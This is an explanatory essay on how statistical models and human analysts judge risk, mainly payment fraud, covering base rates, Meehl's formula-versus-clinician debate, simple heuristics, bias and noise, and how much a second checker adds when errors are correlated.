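# Statistical and Human Risk Assessment: How AI and People Fail on Unfamiliar Cases, Under Ambiguity and Under Workload

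## Two ways of judging risk, and the terms needed to compare them

Risk assessment means judging how likely a case is to turn out badly before the outcome is known. Banks assess payments, doctors assess patients with chest pain, and courts assess defendants awaiting trial. Broadly, there are two methods. Statistical risk assessment uses a formula or a trained model to judge a case from patterns in past cases. Contextual judgement is a person's assessment based on knowledge of the particular situation, including facts that no model received. People also rely on heuristics, which are simple rules that use little of the available information. Comparing the two methods matters in practice because many organisations now use software for the first assessment and ask a person to check it.

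Payment fraud is a convenient example because banks apply both methods to the same stream of payments. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body of British banks, distinguishes two kinds of fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the payment without the account holder's consent. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, so the customer, the phone and the password are all genuine. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 payments a day. One of them is for £2,400, sent at nine in the evening by a 71-year-old customer to an account she has never paid before.

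### From a payment to an alert

The model receives the payment as a row of features, which are numbers that describe it, such as the amount, the hour, how often this customer has paid this account, and how many other people have sent money there this week. Engineers trained the model on past payments whose outcomes the bank knew, adjusting it until its outputs matched those outcomes as closely as possible. It gives each new payment a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the payment resembles past frauds.

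Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, built a typical model of this type, with 300 decision trees, on 6.4 million simulated mobile-money transactions, of which 0.129% were fraudulent. Each tree applies up to six yes-or-no tests to a transaction's features in sequence and produces a small number. The model adds up these numbers and converts the sum into a score. Because later tests depend on earlier results, a feature can strongly affect the score of one payment and barely affect another's. *PersonaAgent* (2026), a system that adds customer and merchant profiles to an existing fraud score, gives an example of two payments with the same merchant record and the same high merchant score. The system raised an alert on the payment that fitted the customer's spending profile only moderately well, which proved to be a real anomaly, and withdrew an alert that proved to be false on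 the payment that fitted the profile closely.

The bank has to choose a threshold above which a score triggers an action. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Brazil's instant-payment network with three possible actions. A passed payment settles immediately and irreversibly, and a blocked one does not settle. An alert holds the payment for review by a human analyst for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which it goes through by default. If the £2,400 payment scores 0.62 and the bank's alert threshold is 0.5, it joins the analyst's queue.

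### What the analyst adds

The analyst sees much of the same data but interprets it differently. She has learned to treat a first payment to a stranger, a round sum and an elderly customer as cues for a scam, and her rule of thumb is to telephone the customer when all three occur together. This rule ignores most of the record. On the phone, however, the customer says that the man she is paying is standing in her kitchen, which is information the record did not contain.

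Real cases can depend on facts like these. UK Finance reports that in April 2025 a bank branch employee called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and had come back because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. Police arrested both roofers on suspicion of fraud. However, UK Finance chose this case as a success story. The scheme the employee used led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests in 2025, but these figures don't show how many calls were mistaken.

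An analyst's feel for a case is also only as good as the conditions in which she acquired it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that its quality depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's opportunity to learn its regularities. An analyst who never hears what became of the payments she passed has little such opportunity. Experience also affects how she uses a model's output. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), fraud analysts reviewed transactions alongside explanations of a model's score. One analyst said she would not use explanations that made no sense, which made the work faster, while another read them carefully and double-checked them.

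### Rules that people use and context that software uses

A heuristic can be a written formula, so both people and machines can use one. *The power of simplicity* describes a Michigan hospital whose doctors sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% needed it. Two researchers gave the doctors a decision tree with three yes-or-no questions, which a clerk or a computer could follow equally well. *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (2018) uses the usual name for such a rule, a fast-and-frugal heuristic, which is frugal because it needs few predictors and fast because it needs little computation. In *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (2023), a learning program produced a short, readable formula for detecting fraud. Its conditions included that the money leaves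 as a transfer to an outside account, and that the amount exceeds or nearly equals the largest of the previous six. A senior fraud expert at a Dutch bank found the formula logically coherent and easier to manage than the rule sets and large models that banks usually run.

Software can also use context. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) applies a language model to news about a bank's customers. A keyword rule flags the word "arrested" wherever it appears, but the language model can distinguish an arrested development project from a man arrested for fraud.

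But more context does not guarantee a better verdict. Sharma gave a language model four tools for looking up transaction details, the scoring model's output and reasons, links between accounts, and similar past cases. On 60 cases with middling scores, half of them fraudulent, this agent was right 39 times. Flagging every score of 0.5 or more was right 43 times. In all eight disagreements, the agent cleared a payment that the score had flagged, and it was wrong in six. One was a large withdrawal through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The agent mentioned the nine senders in its rationale but cleared the payment because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. The sample is small and the language model, Llama 3.3 70B, is well behind those of late 2026, so the result is a warning about persuasive rationales more than a measure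 of what current models can do. Evidence from live use is also scarce. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) examined 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found none with clean figures for the time or cost of a decision, or for whether stated confidence matched results.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Both people and AI systems can make two kinds of error: a miss, which passes a dangerous case as safe, and a false alarm, which flags a safe case as dangerous. Raising the threshold for flagging a case reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) therefore recommends setting the threshold according to investigative capacity and risk tolerance, rather than using the same cutoff at all times.

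*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports counts for one threshold. Of 118,108 transactions, the system caught 1,141 frauds, missed 2,923 and raised 190 false alarms. So 86% of its alerts were correct, but it missed 72% of the frauds. Whether this threshold is worth using depends on the relative costs of false alarms and misses. If one false alarm costs as much as 13 misses, the threshold does worse than flagging nothing (a total cost of 5,393 against 4,064, counting each miss as 1). A much stricter threshold, with 230 frauds caught and 11 false alarms, does slightly better than flagging nothing, with a total cost of 3,977.

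The share of alerts that are real also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous. If 1% of the invented bank's 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches 90% of frauds and flags 5% of safe payments produces 90 true alerts from the 100 frauds and 495 false ones from the 9,900 safe payments. About 15% of its alerts are real. If the base rate were half as high, only about 8% of the same detector's alerts would be real.

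| Base rate | Frauds in 10,000 payments | Frauds caught | Safe payments flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 497.5 | 8.3% |
| 0.04% | 4 | 3.6 | 499.8 | 0.7% |

True alerts halve, while false alerts barely change. The bottom row uses a realistic fraud rate of about one payment in 2,500, the 2025 figure for the UK industry in *Understanding fraud trends as Open Banking continues to grow*, from OBL, the body behind Britain's open-banking system. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the EU's banking authority (EBA) and central bank (ECB), gives a still lower rate for European cards, between 0.014% and 0.016% of payments by number in 2024. The far more selective detector with the 190 false alarms was tested on data in which 3.4% of transactions were fraudulent, and this high rate accounts for much of its apparent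 accuracy. If it caught fraud and wrongly flagged legitimate payments at the same rates when one payment in 2,500 was fraudulent, only about 6% of its alerts would be real.

In general, with base rate b, share of dangerous cases caught c and share of safe cases flagged f:

share of alerts that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rewrites this in terms of the likelihood ratio, c divided by f, which is how many times more likely a dangerous case is to be flagged than a safe one. The invented detector's ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. For half of all flags to be right, the ratio must reach 99 at a base rate of 1% and 199 at a base rate of 0.5%. The derivation uses only Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, so the bound applies to both an analyst's hunches and a neural network's flags.

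Two popular measures, accuracy and AUROC, hide the problem. At a 1% base rate of fraud, a system that passes every payment is 99% accurate but catches no fraud, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random dangerous case above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) recalls the established result that measures of this kind do not change with the base rate, while the share of flags that are correct does. A bank could see a steady AUROC while its analysts' alerts became half as likely to be real. Such effects are easier to see in counts of cases than in percentages, a finding stated in the title of *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*.

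### Shift, ambiguity and workload

Three conditions put strain on either method. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from, or a person gained experience on, and the cases now being judged. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both divide it by what has changed:

- Changed inputs (covariate shift). The bank launches a telephone app and evening payments become common, though an evening payment with given features is no riskier than before.
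- Changed base rate (prior probability shift, or label shift). Police break up a gang and fraud halves, while the remaining frauds look the way frauds always looked.
- Changed link between input and outcome (concept shift). A payment with the same features now carries a different risk.

The third kind of shift is common where there is an opponent. According to EBA (2025), strong customer authentication, the extra proof of identity that European banks must often demand, still works against the frauds it was designed for, but manipulation of payers is rising. A passed identity check is weaker evidence that a payment is legitimate when criminals persuade the real customer to pay. In practice, the kinds of shift occur together. UK Finance recorded a 5% fall in unauthorised losses in 2025 and a 19% rise in authorised ones. Scams in which the victim means to pay the criminal, for an investment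 or a purchase that never materialises, grew by 35%. Many begin with small payments that do not look unusual, so the inputs, the mix of frauds and the meaning of a small payment all changed at once.

Ambiguity is present when information is missing or conflicting, or when competent judges disagree about the right answer. It differs from shift because a familiar kind of case can be ambiguous and a new kind can be clear. The customer on the telephone may have no contract or invoice but say that the builder did good work, and two experienced analysts may then disagree. The label can be uncertain even afterwards. OBL's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports that, according to banks, newer scams blur the line between authorised and unauthorised fraud. This uncertainty carries over to a model trained on such labels.

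Workload is the number, pace and duration of judgements asked of one checker. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that each alert takes 20 minutes and each shift has six productive hours, so the invented bank's 585 daily alerts need 195 hours of work, or about 33 analysts. Halving the base rate saves only two or three analysts, because nearly all the work is false alarms. Workload can also do harm without tiring anyone. In the simulations of Zeimarani and colleagues, 52% of the alerts under one fixed rule expired before anyone looked at them, and scheduling the same analyst hours to match the arrival of payments cut that to 2%. *FAA Framework* (2025) lists "alert fatigue" among the main difficulties of card-fraud investigators. Experiments can easily understate fatigue. An analyst in the 2022 study of explanations found the task much less stressful than real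 reviewing because there were far fewer transactions.

### Describing how errors fall

Error rates alone do not show whether mistakes repeat. A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of case appears. For example, a model trained before investment scams became common might approve the small first payment in every such scam. A distributed error varies between judges or occasions with no single repeated pattern. An analyst on a busy Friday, for instance, might approve a payment that a colleague would have stopped. A second analyst may well catch a distributed error, but running the same model again will repeat a systematic one.

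Bias is the average error in a set of judgements, and noise is the unwanted scatter among them. Suppose one in ten payments of a certain type is fraudulent, so the right estimate is 10%, and five analysts estimate 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%. Their average is 15%, a bias of five percentage points, and the spread around 15% is noise. A model that returns 15% every time has the same bias and no noise. Errors can also be systematic without producing an overall bias. If a model overestimates the risk of new customers and underestimates that of old ones, it is predictably wrong about both groups, but its average error can be zero.

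### Four claims in the common view

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the American business school, begins from a familiar picture, in which AI supplies scale and speed and people supply judgement, and goes on to question it. The picture is older than modern AI. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up in 1951 for air traffic control. It credits people with improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement, and machines with repetitive, routine tasks. Fitts's group added that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and later critics denied that people and computers have fixed strengths at all. As applied to risk assessment, the view contains four claims, and any of them could be false while the rest were true:

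1. People handle unfamiliar cases better than models do.
2. People degrade under load and models do not.
3. AI errors are systematic.
4. Human errors are distributed.

Testing the claim about unfamiliar cases requires comparing people and models on the same cases after a shift. A drop in the model's accuracy is not enough evidence, because people may have lost accuracy too, and a model that loses more may still be more accurate than they are. The claim about load has two parts, one about people and one about machines. The part about people has wide support in principle. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists excessive mental demands among the recognised causes of error. It is harder to establish how large the effect is and at what load it begins.

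Informed writers disagree about whether AI or people make the more systematic errors. The common view is that AI does, but Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue nearly the reverse in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Writing about the chatbots of early 2025, they say that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and rise and fall with fatigue, while language models make mistakes at seemingly random times and on any topic. The common view fits a fixed scoring model better, since it always gives the same payment the same score. Evidence about one kind of AI therefore cannot settle the question for the other. People's errors can also be shared, since analysts who took the same training course and use the same rulebook may repeat one another's mistakes, much as copies of a model do.

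## Theory of accuracy: when formulas beat judgement and when simple rules beat complex ones

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a formula or an expert predicts better when both have the same information. He concluded that a statistical rule would never do worse than a clinician, by which he meant any specialist who judges informally. Comparisons on past cases have mostly supported his conclusion. But the theory behind it applies to a narrower range of problems than people often assume, and it does not settle how complex the formula should be or when to trust an expert's intuition.

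### Meehl's conditions

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out Meehl's conditions for comparing formulas with clinicians. The question must have a small number of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. The formula and the clinician must use the same recorded data, and success must be averaged over many cases. Meehl was comparing two ways of combining recorded information. He thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, and often for gathering the data as well, since someone has to observe a patient's expression and write it down. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, also stress that the test must not reward a formula for fitting chance patterns in the cases used to build it.

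Some of Meehl's contemporaries denied that group statistics could apply to an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life will determine whether he does. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to objections of this kind that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too. Recht places Meehl between the two but closer to Hill. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, nobody had significantly improved on his defence of applying group rates to individuals.

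### Why a group's outcome rate is the best prediction

Recht explains Meehl's result with a standard argument from decision theory. A forecaster makes a prediction p for each of N cases, and each case then has an outcome y, which is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. A scoring rule S(p, y), fixed in advance, sets the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. The forecaster's score is the average penalty over the N cases, so lower is better.

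The next step is to put all cases with identical recorded data into one group. Nothing in the record separates them, so they must all receive the same prediction. Let n be the number of cases in a group and q the share of them that turn out to be frauds. That share incurs the penalty S(p, 1) and the rest incur S(p, 0), which gives:

average penalty = sum over all groups of (n / N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

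Each group's prediction p appears only in its own bracket, so the forecaster can choose the best p for each group separately. The only other things in the bracket are q and the scoring rule. So under any scoring rule, the only fact about a group's members that affects the best prediction is their outcome rate.

Under the Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, the penalty is (p − y)², and the bracket simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove with this data. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the best forecast is the outcome rate. The table applies this to 1,000 past payments at the invented bank, with estimates from an invented analyst.

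| Group | Payments | Frauds | Outcome rate | Lowest possible penalty | Analyst's estimate | Analyst's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known payee | 700 | 7 | 1% | 0.0099 | 5% | 0.0115 |
| New payee, under £1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.0900 | 20% | 0.1000 |
| New payee, £1,000 or more | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.2100 | 50% | 0.2500 |
| All payments | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% | 0.046 | | 0.053 |

The analyst ranks the three groups correctly but overstates every risk. Her average penalty of 0.053 is hardly better than the 0.054 she would have received for giving every payment the overall rate of 5.7%. Inconsistent estimates would increase her penalty just as much. If she estimated 10% for half of the large payments to new payees and 50% for the other half, regardless of which were frauds, her average for the group would be exactly right. But each estimate would be 20 percentage points from the group's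 true rate, and the penalty would again be 0.25.

The same logic applies to decisions. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the bank should hold every payment in a group whose fraud rate is above one in eleven (about 9%) and release the rest. It would hold both groups of payments to new payees. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best policy. He describes Meehl's contest as a rigged game for that reason.

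The derivation applies to people as well as machines. An analyst who answered 1, 10 and 30% would also achieve the lowest possible penalty, but people tend to fall short because they apply their own knowledge inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The experimenter fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula applied only what that clinician seemed to believe, but did so the same way every time.

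Dawes and colleagues report a related result from studies that split expert judgements into three parts: what a weighted sum of the recorded facts would predict, random variation, and a stable remainder that may reflect intuition about how the facts fit together. Only the weighted sum was related to accuracy. This counts against the view that experts do better because they see the whole pattern, at least where the expert has no extra facts.

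### What the derivation leaves out

The outcome rates in the table are known only afterwards, so a working model has to use past rates, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. Recht accepts that if new cases behave completely differently from old ones, neither clinician nor formula can predict them well. A partial change can even reverse their ranking without any human skill. If fraud among large payments to new payees rises from 30% to 50%, a model that still predicts 30% incurs a penalty of 0.29. The analyst who always said 50% now has the lowest possible penalty, 0.25, but only because her old overestimate happens to match the new rate.

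The derivation also compares only forecasters who use nothing but the record. Someone with an additional fact can divide a group that the model has to treat as uniform. Suppose a telephone call lets an analyst split the 100 large payments to new payees into 60 that include 3 frauds and 40 that include 27. Using each group's fraud rate as the forecast would cut the penalty for the 100 payments from 0.21 to 0.12. Contextual judgement can therefore beat a perfect formula if the context is informative and the person gives it about the right weight.

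### The broken leg, and exceptions too rare to count

Meehl's own example of such a fact concerns a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, a fact that the table of past Fridays does not include. A clinician who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going near zero and will almost certainly be right.

Meehl didn't deny that clinicians notice things of this kind. He replied, as Recht quotes him, that if a clinician calls a case different, we have "now to study the success frequency of the clinician's guesses" on such occasions. If those guesses do worse than the table, the clinician should stop making them. This reply has some force because exceptions are easy to imagine. Dawes and colleagues describe a test Dawes ran when his university department began screening graduate applicants by grades and test scores. He told the admissions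 committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screen, then slipped in any rejected applicant with a special strength that the numbers missed. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cutoff with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. However, the test covered only the committee's decisions and did not measure how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

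Dawes and colleagues also point out that if a formula beats clinicians who have more information, the result is clear, but if the clinicians win, the formula might have matched them had its builders included the missing facts. That is a fair defence of formulas when the missing facts recur. A variable for "leg in plaster" is easy to add once somebody has thought of it, but nobody could list everything that might keep a professor at home.

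Meehl's demand is much harder to meet when an exception is rare. Suppose an analyst wants to release flagged payments whenever one unusual circumstance applies, and a miss again costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Releasing them reduces the total cost only if she is right more than ten times in eleven. Even if she made no mistakes, she would need 32 releases to show this at the usual 5% significance level. If the circumstance arises twice a year, that takes 16 years, and the fraudsters will have changed their methods long before then.

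Pooling all her overrides, whatever the reason, would produce a usable count much sooner, but it would mix strong reasons with weak ones. If 60% of her overrides are correct, someone relying on that figure alone would doubt an override based on a broken leg as much as one based on a nervous tone of voice.

Evidence from outside the table gives Meehl's position a better defence. Nobody needs a record of what Professor Glotz does on Fridays when his leg is broken, because experience with other people shows how often someone with a broken leg goes out. Less obvious exceptions lack this kind of evidence. Dishonest roofers also turn up in person, for example, so a payee's presence in the customer's kitchen is weaker evidence than a broken leg, though it may seem as decisive. Without some idea of how often a payee who is present is honest, the analyst can't tell how far to lower her estimate of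 the fraud risk.

Even if an expert handles rare exceptions perfectly, their average score barely improves. If one payment in 10,000 has a fact like the broken leg, and the analyst correctly lowers the estimate for that payment from 90% to zero, the average Brier penalty falls by about 0.00008. That is roughly 1% of the gap between the analyst and the best possible forecaster in the table. An organisation that cares about such cases has to weight them by harm or examine them individually. Recht similarly objects that, for the people a decision affects, the result in their own case matters more than the average.

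### Why ignoring information can reduce error

A separate difficulty concerns the groups themselves. Twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million possible groups, and most of them will contain few past cases or none. A practical model therefore has to estimate risks from cases that are only partly alike, and it can go wrong in doing so. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use a standard result from statistics to argue that a rule which ignores most of the information may make the smaller error:

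total error = bias² + variance + noise

A method can learn different patterns from different samples of data. Bias here is the gap between the true pattern and the average of the learned patterns over all possible samples of a given size. Variance is how widely the learned patterns scatter around that average. Noise here means unpredictability in the outcomes themselves, not scatter among judgements.

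Suppose the true risk of some kind of payment is 10%. A bank trains a flexible model on five different samples of past payments and gets estimates of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20%. They average 10%, so the bias is zero, but the variance is 50 (in squared percentage points). A cruder rule, given the same samples, produces estimates of 12, 13, 13, 13 and 14%. Its bias is 3 points and its variance is 0.4, so its mean squared error is 3² + 0.4 = 9.4, compared with 50 for the flexible model. The cruder rule is much more accurate even though its estimates are too high on average. Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same effect when they fitted curves to 30 noisy temperature readings. A simple curve that could not reproduce the true pattern predicted better than a very flexible one that could.

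One way to simplify is equal weighting, or tallying, which counts the cues that point towards danger and ignores differences in their importance. A parole score from 1928, an early success for statistical prediction, worked this way. Tallying does well when outcomes are hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer cases for each cue, and when the cues overlap. Dawes and colleagues explain that it often loses little accuracy because, when cues tend to rise and fall together, any two weighted sums that count each cue in the right direction will rank cases similarly.

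Take-the-best is simpler still. It decides which of two cases ranks higher on some measure, such as risk, in three steps:

1. Look at the cues in order of validity, which is the share of correct answers each cue gives when it can separate two cases.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cases differ.
3. Choose the case that this cue favours, and ignore all remaining cues.

Imagine that the bank's analyst has time for one more payment and two are waiting.

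| Cue (invented validity) | Payment A | Payment B |
|---|---|---|
| Payee received money from many strangers this week (80%) | No | No |
| First payment to this payee (70%) | Yes | No |
| £1,000 or more (60%) | No | Yes |
| Sent in the evening (55%) | No | Yes |

The first cue is tied, so take-the-best uses the second and selects payment A for her. Tallying would select payment B, because B has two warning signs and A has one.

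Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison across 20 data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates. Multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for every cue, fitted the known data best. On new cases, take-the-best was the most accurate on average, and tallying also beat regression. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, against 7.7 for the other two. Experienced decision theorists had expected it to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. In a task comparing city populations, take-the-best also beat nearest-neighbour and tree-learning programs at every sample size.

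Even in this research, simple rules are not always more accurate. Take-the-best assesses each cue on its own, while a more complex version recalculates each cue's validity after accounting for the cues already consulted. The complex version did better in one artificial environment, although take-the-best had no bias there, and worse in another. Variance explained nearly all of the difference in both. The competing models in these tests are also old, and the problems were much smaller than a bank's. Variance affects a fraud model trained on millions of payments far less, so there is little reason to replace it with a simple rule for routine cases, but more reason to try one on a scam with only twenty known examples.

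### Stable worlds and changing ones

Gigerenzer and Brighton go further and claim that flexible methods that need a lot of data suit large samples and fairly stable conditions, while simple heuristics suit small samples and conditions that may change in unforeseen ways. The formula for total error supports the claim about sample size, but it does not by itself establish the claim about change, because it describes repeated samples from one fixed pattern. If fraudsters learn to avoid a particular cue, for example, a simple rule may rely on that cue while a complex model may have others to use.

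Some of their evidence does involve the passage of time. In one study, researchers tested 14 sophisticated investment methods by using each to choose a portfolio for the following month from the previous ten years of share prices. They then moved the ten-year window forward a month and repeated the test. None of the methods consistently earned better returns than dividing the money equally among the available funds. Equal division doesn't use past prices, so it can't rely on patterns that no longer hold. That is an advantage in investing, where past prices are a notoriously weak guide, but it may not carry over to fraud or medicine.

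The success of a written heuristic also does not show that people's own judgements are good. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook by an author who could not reconcile the research on clinical judgement with the research on heuristics, considers three explanations. The experiments on clinicians may be unlike their normal work, everyday heuristics may fail in the clinic, or clinical judgement may itself be a quick heuristic that is about as accurate as an unaided brain can manage. Much of the conflict arises because Meehl compared people with formulas, whereas the accuracy tests of take-the-best compared one formula with another. Researchers also dispute whether most people use such rules. Gigerenzer and Brighton think the evidence shows that they often do, but *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) calls their arguments and reanalysis conceptually and methodologically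 problematic.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. They therefore argue that it requires a predictable environment and a chance to learn it, which in practice means long experience with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, though they couldn't at first explain how, and interviewers later identified cues that were missing from the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition, and picking individual shares mostly doesn't either.

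Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. A fraud analyst faces a milder version of this problem. When she blocks a payment, she may never learn whether it was legitimate, so every block can look like a success.

Experts have trouble telling which of their intuitions are sound. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often reflects how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. Skill also varies between tasks within the same job, so an auditor may be expert with figures such as unpaid invoices and much weaker on signs of fraud. But Kahneman and Klein think genuine experts can recognise when a case fits no familiar category. This is a more modest skill than judging the case correctly, which suggests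 treating a sense that "this one is different" as a reason to investigate before overruling the formula.

The conditions for trusting an algorithm are demanding too. Its builders need an adequate list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and a low chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Where they can meet these conditions, Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people in environments where the cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently, and in highly predictable environments, where people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses.

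### Common ground and the problem of change

In all three positions, accuracy depends on how well a method fits its task. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. Meehl and his successors, Gigerenzer and Brighton, and Kahneman and Klein would all expect a consistent rule to do well where cues are weak and outcomes noisy. None of them gives a reason to think that people are generally better than models at unfamiliar cases. To do better than a model on such a case, a person needs a relevant fact that the model lacks, or experience that still applies.

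These papers differ more over what to do when conditions change. Gigerenzer and Brighton favour simple rules. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces judgement and to watch for changes in its environment, though they note that operators tend to become less vigilant once an algorithm is making the decisions. Dawes and colleagues argue that a statistical model's builders can adjust it as new outcomes arrive, whereas few clinicians systematically check how their patients fared years later. This argument is persuasive where outcomes arrive quickly. In the first weeks of a new scam, no outcomes are available yet, so an analyst who notices something odd still has no reliable fraud rate to use instead of the model's.

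## Theory of repeated and shared errors: what a second checker adds

No analyst or model catches every fraud, so organisations often add a second check. How much it helps depends on whether the two checkers are wrong about the same cases. Even an accurate second checker catches no additional fraud if it misses every fraud the first one missed, while a mediocre one can help a lot if it makes its mistakes on different cases.

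### Bias, noise and averaging

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias to a team's shots landing close together but off target, and noise to shots that scatter. For numerical estimates, the two kinds of error add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The equation compares each estimate with the right estimate, not with what happened to one payment. Noise here therefore excludes the unpredictability of outcomes, which Gigerenzer and Brighton's formula includes in noise. In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the equation trivial but extremely important, because it makes noise as serious a source of error as bias.

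The five analysts estimated a risk of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25% when the right answer was 10%. Their squared errors average 75 (in squared percentage points). Bias accounts for 25, since their average estimate is five points too high, and noise accounts for the other 50. Averaging the five estimates gives 15%, with a squared error of 25. This removes the noise but leaves the bias, so the result is no better than a model that always answers 15%.

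Noise has several sources. Level noise is a lasting difference between people's average judgments, for example when one analyst rates every payment as riskier than her colleagues do. Pattern noise is a difference in how people react to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments over time. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies these categories to radiotherapy and treats occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

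How much a second opinion can help depends on these sources of error. Suppose the analysts' noise is 50, of which 40 comes from lasting differences between people and 10 from occasion noise. Suppose also that each analyst's deviation from the group's average is independent of the others'.

| Estimate used | Bias² | Lasting differences | Occasion noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
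| One analyst, asked once | 25 | 40 | 10 | 75 |
| The same analyst, asked twice | 25 | 40 | 5 | 70 |
| Two analysts | 25 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Ten analysts | 25 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| A model that always answers 15% | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Asking the same person to judge a case again barely helps, because she brings the same habits both times. Asking a colleague helps much more, but no number of colleagues will get the error below 25. A bank that assigns one analyst to each payment will not see this noise, which shows up only when several people judge the same case or one person judges it repeatedly.

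### The effective number of judges

In the table, the analysts share nothing except the overall bias. But colleagues who took the same course may also share habits that analysts elsewhere lack. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates an error common to all judges, an error common to those who sit on the same panel, and each judge's own error. Averaging within a panel reduces only the judges' own errors. The panel's shared habits remain, as bias does, even if they would count as noise in a survey of the whole industry.

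A short calculation shows how quickly the benefit runs out. Let k judges have errors with the same variance V, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rV, divided by k². This simplifies to:

variance of the average = (V / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the judges were independent, the variance would be V divided by their number. The panel is therefore worth as much as this many independent judges:

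effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When the correlation (r) between judges' errors is 0.3, three judges are worth 1.9 independent ones and ten are worth 2.7. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.3 here, however many judges are added. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a guide for votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to the errors of nine language models and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

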